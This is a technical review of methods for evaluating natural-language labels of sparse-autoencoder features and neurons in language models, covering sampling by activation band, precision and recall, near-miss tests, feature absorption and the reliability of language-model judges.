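Labels written from a feature's strongest activations can be wrong about its weaker ones. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels are concise and good for ruling out passages where the feature is inactive, but they match fewer of the passages where it activates weakly. Scoring the labels only on the strongest examples hides this weakness. Drawing examples from the whole range of activations helps, though it sometimes produces labels too vague to be useful.

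Weak activations often seem to mean something different from strong ones. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B five passages that activated the same feature, four from the strongest tenth of activations and one from the weakest, and asked which was the odd one out. The model was right 51% of the time, compared with the roughly 20% expected if strength made no difference to the meaning. With one strong passage among four weak ones, it did no better than chance, as one would expect if the weak activations had little in common.

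A label can also depend on which dataset the examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia sentences began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each pattern would have made a convincing label on its own.

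To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. However, they also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which there was no reason to think meaningful. Neurons had on average 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the sentences farthest in any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each dataset also fills its own region of the space, so the farthest sentences differ in topic from one dataset to another. A clear pattern among the top examples is therefore weak evidence that the unit represents anything.

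Those results were for neurons and random directions, but the scores of SAE features are unstable too. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a score reflects lasting differences between features, counting anything below 0.5 as poor. When they changed the text collection on the small model Pythia-160M, the figure was between 0.03 and 0.15 for all four scores. A feature can reasonably score differently on computer code than on Wikipedia, but scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. Drawing new examples from the same collection gave figures from −0.02 to 0.35. Average scores changed much less, so they can still describe a whole SAE, but one score from one draw is hardly any guide to a particular feature.

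Whether a feature gets a label at all depends on the data. In an SAE with about 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features never activated in 10 million tokens of web text. Only 1% never activated on another collection that was closer to the SAE's training data.

Scoring a label on the same passages that suggested it is circular, so careful pipelines set some passages aside. A less obvious circularity remains if both sets come from the same pool. Suppose the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly are all about coffee. Five of them produce the label "coffee" and five others confirm it. If the feature also activates on "coffin", as one of Ronge and colleagues' features did, this procedure will not detect it.

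The layout of the test items can also reveal the answers. Neuronpedia cut its stored passages to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak is exactly in the middle in 91% of the activating passages. Chen tested a rule for the fuzzing task that answers yes if the middle token is marked, without using the label. The rule scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for language models that had read the label and 0.5 for guessing. Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random, the rule's score would fall to 0.880. The language models rarely followed the rule in the few cases where it was wrong, so they were probably not exploiting it much.

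Chen's remedy is worth adopting for any label score. It is to report how well the best label-free rule does on the same items, and to repeat the scoring with labels swapped between features. On passages cut at random positions, one commercial model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right labels and 0.013 when given swapped ones, a difference that can only come from the labels.

### Both tests applied to GPT-4's labels

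Huang and colleagues ran activation and manipulation tests on labels that Bills and colleagues had published. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8, so the labels they tested were supposed to be good.

For the activation test, they built two sets of sentences per neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each into a sentence. For the second, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron was active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the words there fit the label. The first set measures the neuron's recall and the second measures its precision. Huang and colleagues swap the two names because they grade the label as a predictor.

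Recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50, meaning that half of the places where these neurons were active had nothing to do with their labels. The neuron for "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. A label's original score also did not predict how well it did in this test (the correlation was −0.1), although the original scores covered a narrow range.

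The manipulation tests used tasks that depend on the labelled concept. For example, the prompt "The year after 2023 is" should lead to 2024. If a neuron carries the year, setting it to its value on "The year after 2000 is" should change the model's answer to 2001. This is stricter than checking for any change in the output, because it requires a specific answer. The tasks covered unit conversion, comparing numbers, verb tense and the capitals of countries.

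Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer in this way. They also swapped groups of neurons, which they chose by GPT-4 label, at random, or by how closely each neuron's activation tracked the relevant words in the test sentences. Choosing by label worked about as well as choosing at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. Choosing by activation worked far better. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons on that measure accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

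The failure of single neurons may be due less to the labels than to the choice of unit, since a network can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the labels, because the layer did contain neurons that mattered for the task, and they could be identified by measuring activation directly but not by using the labels. These figures don't apply to SAE features, which were meant to be better units than neurons, but they do show that a label can have a high simulation score and still fail both tests.

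### Labels written from effects

If a label drawn from examples misses what a feature does, one remedy is to write the label from the feature's effects on the model's output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this on SAE features and neurons from several models.

VocabProj reads the effect off the feature's decoder direction $d$, without running the model on any text. It treats the direction as if it were the model's final activation and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary,

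$$w = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(d),$$

where LayerNorm is the model's last rescaling step and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into token scores. A language model then writes a label from the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens. TokenChange measures the effect instead. It clamps the feature to a high value on 32 short passages and writes the label from the tokens whose scores change most. VocabProj is cheaper but assumes that the direction reaches the end of the model more or less intact, and it works worse in early layers.

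Two tests compared these labels with the usual ones, which come from strongly activating examples. In the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passed if the average activation was higher on the first five by any amount, which is a low bar. In the output test, the model under study continued openings such as "I think" with the feature clamped, then did the same with each of two random features clamped. GPT-4o mini had to pick which of the three sets of texts fit the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

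Labels drawn from examples did better on the input test, while labels drawn from effects did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels based on both kinds of evidence did best overall. For SAE features in Gemma 2, these combined labels beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests, but success on the output test still reached only about 66% for residual stream features and 45% to 50% for MLP features.

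The gain helps anyone who wants a useful description, but it doesn't mean that more features meet the two-part criterion. One of their features activates on text about business competition and pushes the output toward war. The two concepts are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", and a label that names both can pass the input test because of "business competition" and the output test because of "war". Tested separately, "business competition" fails on manipulation and "war" fails on activation. The feature could still meet the criterion if the tester restated the concept as something like "war as a metaphor for competition" and that concept passed both tests.

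Such cases are common. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they described different aspects that combined into a fuller meaning. For another 23%, the label from effects was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. The method also does not distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it.

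Labels drawn from a feature's effects on output can also help find text that activates it. Some features never activate on the text researchers try, so they have no examples to label. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts from the output labels and tokens of such features in Gemma 2, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the activated features needed only a start marker and a single token. Because these labels come from effects, the activations provide a fresh check on them.

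### People and models as judges

All of these scores, including Anthropic's 0-to-3 rubric, depend on a language model's judgement of whether text fits a label. Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with people's ratings of 81 labels on 700 passages. The rank correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so the scores are related to human judgement but cannot replace it for a single feature.

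Agreement is higher when people and models do the same task. In the main experiment of Paulo and Belrose, the judge saw four passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and had to pick the odd one out without being given a label. People were right 64% of the time on 105 features of a small language model, and 78% when the passages had strong activations. The rank correlation between their accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.83. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. The human judges were the two researchers themselves, so outsiders might agree less. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right only 27% of the time.

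More recent judges also do well on individual answers. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated GPT-5 mini's work on 30 features, and 97.3% of their predictions matched the model's, but the resulting scores correlated at only 0.74. This can happen because a few disagreements are enough to reorder features with similar scores. When testing one feature, it is therefore better to have people check a sample of the judge's answers on that feature than to rely on a general agreement rate.

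Agreement with people also doesn't show what the passages have in common. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied the odd-one-out task to a protein model, whose tokens include amino acids. A rule that compared only which amino acids were marked was right in 36.3% of trials, versus 34.3% for the language-model judge. Of the 17 features that passed with the judge, 16 also passed with the rule. Similarly, if a language-model feature's passages all contained the word "coffee", people would easily find the odd one out, but the result wouldn't show whether the feature responds to that word or to any word that begins with "coff".

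### Descriptions that rebuild the activation

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) instead checks a description by rebuilding the activation from it. One language model turns an activation vector into text, another turns the text back into a vector, and reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt vector match the original (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). A description therefore has to carry information about the activation, which a plausible label need not do. However, it describes the whole vector at one token, so it has no precision or recall for a particular feature. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the text is true, since a false phrase can still help the second model if the pair uses it consistently. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks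 But Doesn't Say*, notes that the descriptions can contain false claims, but also that Anthropic changed the model's output in some cases by editing them. Those edits provide the kind of evidence needed for the manipulation test, but only for the examples Anthropic tried.

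## Is the concept present when the feature is active?

To measure precision, a tester collects tokens on which the feature was active and calculates the share where the concept is present. The result depends heavily on which activations the tester picks and what the judge knows about them.

### Sampling and weighting

A sound procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a large amount of ordinary text and record the feature's activation at every token.
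2. Divide the non-zero activations into bands from weak to strong, and draw the same number at random from each band, using many different documents.
3. Mark the chosen token in each passage, and mix in passages with a marked token on which the feature was inactive.
4. Have a judge apply the written rule for the concept to every marked token without seeing the activations.
5. Average the results for the bands, weighting each band by its share of all activations.

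If band $k$ contains a share $w_k$ of the activations and the concept is present at a share $p_k$ of them, then

$$\text{precision} = \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

Suppose a feature was active on 10,000 tokens and the judge checked 100 from each band.

| Band | Number of activations | Share with the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7,000 | 20% |
| Medium | 2,500 | 70% |
| Strong | 500 | 98% |

The precision is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.98, or about 36%. An unweighted average would give 63%, and a tester who looked only at strong activations would report 98%. The margin of error is about ±6 percentage points. Most of it comes from the weak band, so extra judgments are most useful there.

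The inactive passages in step 3 are a check on the judge. Few random passages are about coffee, so a judge who finds coffee in many of them is applying the rule too loosely.

Sampling from all tokens at random, instead of from the feature's activations, doesn't work for rare features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a feature active on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing none of the feature's activations, in which case it can't test the label.

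Another option is to weight each token by its activation. If the average activations in the three bands are 1, 4 and 8, about 59% of the feature's total activation falls on the concept. This is relevant to how much the feature contributes to the model's computation, since Bricken and colleagues argue that larger activations have larger effects on the output. Someone who sees the feature active and wants to know whether the concept is present needs the 36% figure.

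### Two ways to judge presence

For concepts tied to particular characters, a formula can replace the judge. Bricken and colleagues scored how much more likely a string $s$ is in, say, Arabic-script text than in text generally:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid \text{Arabic})}{P(s)} = \log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}.$$

The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, and the right-hand side is easy to compute because Arabic characters have their own ranges in Unicode, the standard numbering of characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, so a string written entirely in it has a ratio of about 1/0.0013, or 770. A string with any other character has a ratio close to zero. Since earlier text can affect a feature's activation, each token gets the highest score among the strings ending at it.

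Arabic script made up 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature was active. The share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

The formula can also be wrong. For DNA sequences, it accepted only the letters A, T, C and G, so it rejected "TGG AGT" because of the space. Bricken and colleagues examined a sample of passages and found that the feature was right in all but two of the cases where it disagreed with the formula. A test that relied on the formula alone would have underestimated the feature's precision. The researchers chose these features because their concepts were easy to define, and they note that a formula for something like text about fantasy games would be hard to write.

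For more abstract concepts, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on a four-point rubric:

| Score | Relation between the concept and the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant throughout |
| 1 | Only vaguely related, or related to the context but not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | Loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
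| 3 | Cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

Templeton and colleagues did this for four features, which they labeled the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations all fit the label very well, but weaker ones fit less well. For example, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks, and the transit feature on instructions about which through-holes to use for mechanical parts. They suggest that weak activations might express low confidence or a loosely related idea, that the SAE might separate features imperfectly, or that the label might be slightly wrong.

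The four features again had straightforward meanings, so the results don't show how a typical feature would do. To get a precision figure from the rubric, the tester must also decide which scores count as "present". A passage about Alcatraz might get a 2 for the bridge feature. Counting that as present would be generous if the concept is the bridge, but correct if the concept is San Francisco landmarks. The rubric refers to highlighted text, so the judge knows where the feature was active and may look for a connection. Highlighting tokens in inactive passages as well removes that clue.

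### Rare concepts

A feature that is almost never active by mistake can still have low precision if its concept is rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of contexts that contain the concept, $R$ the recall, and $q$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of contexts without the concept on which the feature is active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)\,q}.$$

Suppose the concept occurs in 0.1% of contexts, and the feature has 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. In a million contexts, 1,000 contain the concept, and the feature is active on 800 of them. It is also active on 999 of the 999,000 contexts without the concept. Its precision is 800/1,799, or about 44%, so most of its activations are false positives.

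In a test set where half of the contexts contain the concept, the same feature is active on 800 of every 1,000 contexts with the concept and on one of every 1,000 without it, so its precision is 800/801, or 99.9%.

A balanced test set is also too small to correct the precision figure afterwards. If a feature's false-positive rate is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no false activations in 1,000 contexts that lack the concept. Zero in 1,000 is statistically compatible with a rate of up to about 0.3%, which would give a precision of only 21% in ordinary text. A precision of 90% would require a rate below about 1 in 11,000, and confirming that takes tens of thousands of contexts.

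Sampling the feature's activations from ordinary text avoids this problem, because the sample already reflects how rare the concept is. The measured precision still applies only to that kind of text. On a website where 10% of contexts contained the concept, the same feature would have a precision of 99%.

Only 0.13% of tokens are in Arabic script, yet they make up 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is active. The feature must therefore be about 3,300 times as likely to be active on an Arabic token as on any other.

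### Near misses

High precision in ordinary text doesn't prove the label is right. Suppose a feature labeled "coffee" is active on every word that starts with "coff", and that "coffee" is 20 times as common as "coffin" in the text. If those are the only two such words, the feature's precision for coffee is 20/21, or 95%. Near misses, which should activate the feature under a rival explanation but not under the label, can expose the error. The "coffin" and "exposure" features described earlier, and a third from Ronge and colleagues, show how to choose them.

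| Label | Rival explanation | Both predict activation | Only the rival does | Only the label does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| references to coffee (29/30028) | the letters "coff" | coffee | coffin | espresso |
| the word "Morocco" and related concepts (18/6893) | the letters "mor" | Morocco | morsel, morals | Casablanca |
| exposure to hazards or influential experiences (18/14711) | the word "exposure" in any sense | exposure to loud noise | exposure of a photograph | breathing in asbestos |

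The Morocco feature, like the other two, was active on the inputs where only its rival label predicts activation. These activations are strong evidence against the labels as written, even though they come from a few passages. They can't be used to estimate the labels' precision, because near misses are much rarer in ordinary text than in a test designed around them. The last column lists further suggested inputs for testing recall.

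Surrounding words can also produce near misses. Feature 18/7546, labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was active after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison" and "drank poison", but not on "coffee" by itself. Poison in a cup is arguably a drink, so the written rule has to specify whether these activations are mistakes. Feature 17/17320, labeled as topics related to coffee, was active on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". The activation on "Africa" is correct if the rule counts any token in a passage about coffee, but false if it counts only words for coffee.

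Words with several meanings allow such tests on a large scale. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, used sentences in which people had tagged the meaning of each word, such as "bank" for a lender or the side of a river. For each feature, they divided the difference between its average activations on the two meanings by the standard deviation. They called a feature sense-blind if the result was below 0.5. In SAEs for two small models, 18% to 36% of the features active on such words were sense-blind, and using an SAE with four times as many features did not lower this share.

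That range doesn't measure how often labels are wrong, since a feature for nouns should ignore the difference between two nouns. But one of their examples is clearly mislabeled. A GPT-2 feature labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" was active on 47.5% of all inputs and sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but it seems more likely to track something very general, since so many of the words are unrelated.

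For an abstract label, the tester can insert words that usually accompany the concept into text where the concept is absent. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this with candidate features that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated tokens into non-reasoning text activated 45% to 90% of the candidates. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated them. Some inserted words, such as "therefore", may add a little reasoning to the text, but this is unlikely to explain so many activations. The percentages don't apply to SAE features in general, because the candidates were chosen by comparing two kinds of text, which tends to select features for typical words.

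### How much context a feature uses

A newer measure helps the tester decide which near misses to write. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, calculate how widely the influences on a feature's activation are spread over the preceding text. Let $f$ be the activation at token $T$, and $e_t$ the vector with which the model starts at an earlier token $t$, or at $T$ itself. The influence of token $t$ is the squared size of the change in $f$ per small change in $e_t$:

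$$J_t = \left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_t}\right\|_2^2, \qquad p_t = \frac{J_t}{\sum_{s\le T} J_s}, \qquad H = -\sum_{t\le T} p_t \log_2 p_t.$$

The nonlocality $H$ is the entropy of the influences, in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the influence and 3 if eight tokens share it equally. The maximum is 7 because the context was 128 tokens long. Each feature's $H$ is averaged over its 32 strongest activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scored near the bottom of the range, and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scored 5.0, the same as if 32 tokens had equal influence.

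Lin and colleagues compared the nonlocality measure with the token-insertion test of Ma and colleagues. They paired features that inserted tokens could activate with features that depended on context, and the context-dependent feature had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of pairs. The two groups overlap a lot, with averages of 4.19 and 4.71 bits in one layer, so the measure can't classify a feature reliably by itself.

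The measure is more useful when it contradicts a label. Lin and colleagues examined 25 features that a published method selects for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Steering with all 25 raised the share of attacks that the model resisted from 51% to 89%. But 21 of them had a nonlocality of zero, because they were active almost only at the first position of the prompt, where there is no earlier text to use. Those 21 produced the improvement, and steering with the other four had almost no effect, so the improvement is not evidence that the features recognize harmful intent.

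A feature's nonlocality suggests what to test. If it is low, the tester should try other words with similar letters and other meanings of the same word. If it is high, it is better to keep the typical words and change what the passage is about. Low nonlocality doesn't make a label wrong, since a feature for "Robert" needs only one word. The measure also probably wouldn't expose the coffin problem, because a feature for coffee words and one for the letters "coff" could each need only a single word.

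### Features that are active almost everywhere

Some features can be ruled out before anyone reads a passage. The tokens on which the concept and the feature coincide can't outnumber the concept's instances, so

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\text{share of tokens with the concept}}{\text{share of tokens on which the feature is active}}.$$

Ronge and colleagues list a feature labeled as mentions of climate change and its impacts (15/3179) that is active on 96.67% of tokens. Even if 1% of tokens were about climate change, the feature's precision could be at most about 1%. For a precision of 90%, about 87% of tokens would have to be about climate change. Another feature, labeled "references to accountability and oversight in institutional settings" (30/24133), is active on 93.88% of tokens, so its precision is low for the same reason.

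Features that are active very often can still be meaningful. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no frequently active features, but removing the directions of the same number of rarer features did not have this effect. The frequent features therefore reflect something in the model and are not just a product of SAE training.

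Some frequent features track properties that are present at a large share of tokens, such as the position in a sentence, whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, or which letter the next token will start with. A feature like this could have high precision for the right concept. But Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the frequent features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

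They also found features whose topic seems to change from one text to the next. One pair of features had nearly opposite directions, and the active one switched when the subject changed. In one text, the pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. The sample should cover many documents, because if all the judged passages came from one, such a feature could appear to have high precision for a label that fails in other documents.

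A test that excludes frequently active features would miss a sizable share of an SAE's activation. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently active features typically account for 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and for over 30% in some SAEs. The features with the largest shares were also less interpretable than the others.

The special start token at the beginning of every text causes a different problem. Ronge and colleagues found that a feature labeled "monetary values and financial information" (20/6246) reached an activation of 156 on this token, and that activations on it can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary text. Because the start token occurs only once per text, it hardly changes a precision based on counting tokens, but it can dominate a precision weighted by activation. It can also distort activation bands. If ordinary activations reach only 10 and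 the tester divides the range up to 156 into ten equal bands, every ordinary activation falls into the lowest band. The tester should therefore leave the start token out and report the activation on it separately. A high value there doesn't refute the label, since in many cases steering such features still changed the output in line with their labels.

### Choosing a threshold

So far, any activation above zero has counted as active. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses the same convention to compute precision on artificial data, where the true features are known. A higher threshold can turn a failure into a pass. In the earlier example with 10,000 activations, it has this effect:

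| Activations that count | Precision | Correct activations kept |
|---|---|---|
| All | 36% | 100% |
| Medium and strong | 75% | 62% |
| Strong only | 98% | 13% |

With a pass mark of 90%, this feature passes only if the tester ignores 95% of its activations. The Arabic feature also fails at a threshold of zero, where it scores 81%, but passes at a threshold of 5, where it scores 98%.

Raising the threshold is legitimate if the claim is limited to activations above it. "Activations above 5 indicate Arabic script" is useful, but it doesn't apply to a token with an activation of 2. There is also good reason to ignore very weak activations. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting them to zero can improve precision without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse, which suggests that they carry little information.

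Thresholds are hard to compare between SAEs. The SAEs in Llama Scope have a built-in threshold, so some weak activations that would count in another SAE never appear. The tester should choose the threshold on one set of passages and measure precision on another, because a threshold chosen for its high precision on one set will usually give lower precision on new passages.

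## Is the feature active when the concept is present?

A feature's activating examples exclude every instance of the concept that the feature missed, so to measure recall, a tester has to collect instances of the concept regardless of whether the feature activates on them.

### How to measure recall

1. List the kinds of instance that the written rule covers. For coffee, these might be drinks, beans, equipment and cafés.
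2. Collect instances of each kind without looking at the feature's activations, and have a judge confirm that each one meets the rule.
3. Mark the tokens on which the feature should be active.
4. Run the model, and count an instance as a hit if the activation at a marked token is above the threshold used for precision.
5. Do the same for similar texts without the concept, so that a feature active on nearly everything doesn't pass.
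6. Report the share of hits for each kind, then average the shares, weighting each kind by how common it is in ordinary text.

The result can depend on which tokens are chosen in step 3. Every coffee feature that Ronge and colleagues found active on "cappuccino" was active only on its token "app". A tester who checked only the last token of each word would record all of these features as inactive. It is safer to mark the whole word, and to mark equally long stretches in the texts without the concept, because a feature has more chances to be active by accident on a longer stretch.

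With 100 instances, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. With ten instances, eight hits are compatible with a true recall from 44% to 97%.

### Where the instances come from

The best source of test examples is text that people have annotated for some other purpose, because the annotators knew nothing about the feature and marked where the concept is absent as well as where it is present. A few concepts don't need annotators. For example, spelling alone shows whether a word starts with S. For most abstract concepts, though, suitable annotated text is hard to find.

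A language model can write examples of almost any concept, but it tends to write typical ones. Most of its sentences about coffee will contain the word "coffee", so a feature that responds only to that word would seem to have high recall for the concept. Asking the model for each kind of example separately, and for some passages that avoid the obvious word, reduces this bias.

Testing a feature on translated text helps show whether it responds to a concept or only to a particular word. For their German and Japanese tests, Ronge and colleagues translated an English passage using a different model from the one they were studying, and had native speakers check the translations. One passage per language is enough to show that a feature can activate across languages, but not how reliably it does.

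Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features active on a text stayed active when it was paraphrased, which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. They used SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small model. Features active on at least half of all inputs stayed active 96% to 100% of the time. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the figure was 59% to 65% on one set of texts and 47% on a larger one. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each text before applying the SAE, so these figures may not hold for single tokens. Some of this drop is also correct behavior, because a feature for a particular word should be inactive when the paraphrase replaces that word.

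Instances of the concept should also appear in varied contexts. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences like "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding one to five adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features originally active on the noun. Some of those features may never have represented the noun, but any that did should have stayed active, because the noun was still present. Small deliberate changes to an input can also alter which features activate, so a feature's recall on ordinary text may not hold for text written to avoid detection.

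### Recall without a label

When recall is low, either the feature is unreliable or its label is too broad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) ruled out the second explanation in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* by not using a label.

For each feature, they took 15 passages that activate it from 2 million tokens of text. Ten had the strongest activations, and the other five came from a random draw that favored stronger ones. Each passage consisted of the activating token and the ten tokens on each side of it. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote ten new passages with the same traits as the 15. The feature's score, which they call sensitivity, is the share of the new passages that activate it. In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were too general.

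The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 2,061 features tested scored well. But of the 1,347 whose labels had an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. The correlation between sensitivity and label score was only 0.24, so a high label score doesn't reliably indicate high sensitivity.

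These low scores would mean little if GPT-4.1 mini had written poor passages. To check this, people compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from:

| Source of the text | Number | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| New passages that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Real activating passages | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
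| Passages written for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The raters scored the failed passages almost as highly as the real ones and called only one failed passage unrelated. The samples are small, and at least one of the researchers was among the raters, but the result is good evidence that the features failed to activate on suitable text. A few of the lowest scores may still be too low. Of the eight features with high label scores and a sensitivity of zero, three had new passages that began right at the target word, so the model had no earlier context.

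A feature with low sensitivity misses even text that closely resembles its own examples, which counts against any label. High sensitivity supports only a narrow label. If a feature labeled "harmful requests" is active only on requests about weapons, the new passages will also be about weapons, so the feature could score 100% while missing every request about fraud. Sensitivity therefore doesn't replace a recall test on the labeled concept.

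Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often the features activate, and it also appeared in smaller SAEs of seven different designs. The averages cover only features that had at least 15 examples and still activated on at least 90% of them after the researchers shortened the text. This rule excluded 51% of features at the smallest width and 79% at the largest, including any that need a long context.

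The effect of sparsity is less clear. At a given width, Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features per token. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports the opposite for its rarer features. In SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the strongest features, the share of these rarer features that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65% to 50% as that number rose from 32 to 128, while width made almost no difference. The proposed explanation is that many rare features are only just strong enough to be kept, so a slight change in wording lets other features displace them. The two studies used different texts and different features, and the GPT-2 experiment used widths only up to about 12,000. Neither study gives a rule for predicting a particular feature's recall.

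### Absorption

A feature can fail to activate on some instances of its concept because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this "absorption" in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and studied it with spelling. They gave Gemma 2 2B words to spell and trained a linear probe to read each word's first letter from the model's activations. They then looked for the SAE feature that best matched the probe for each letter.

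In layer 3, feature 6510 seemed to stand for "starts with S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", although the probe could detect the initial S and the model could spell the word. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as feature 6510's was, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction. Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from feature 1085, ablating it had no significant effect. The model still had the information that "short" starts with S, but it was in a feature that nobody would have labeled "starts with S".

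Training favors this arrangement because of the sparsity penalty. Let $g$ and $s$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $g$ the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short". The model's activation is $g$ on "sun" and $g+s$ on "short".

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder directions | $g$ and $s$ | $g$ and $g+s$ |
| Active on "sun" | The first | The first |
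| Active on "short" | Both | Only the second |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly, but absorption has the lower penalty. This remains true if the penalty multiplies each activation by the length of its decoder direction, since $g+s$ has length √2, which is less than 2. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the proof by Chanin and colleagues covers only one family of solutions and doesn't show that the best possible SAE would absorb. But when they trained an SAE on artificial data with this structure, it did absorb. The general concept was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, always alongside the general one. The general feature was active only on the 20% of inputs that had the general concept without the specific one, so its recall was 80%.

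They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main features are completely inactive and a single other feature dominates. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the measurement from first letters to families of concepts, and separately scores cases where the main features supply only part of the concept's direction.

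The specific concept can also lose out. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as its members. If $k$ members are present, using one shared direction saves $k-1$ activations but loses what is particular to each member. With $\alpha$ for the size of that loss, the shared direction becomes cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With two members and $\alpha = 0.5$, this happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. A tester looking for a "banana" feature might then find only a fruit feature, which would have high recall for bananas but low precision.

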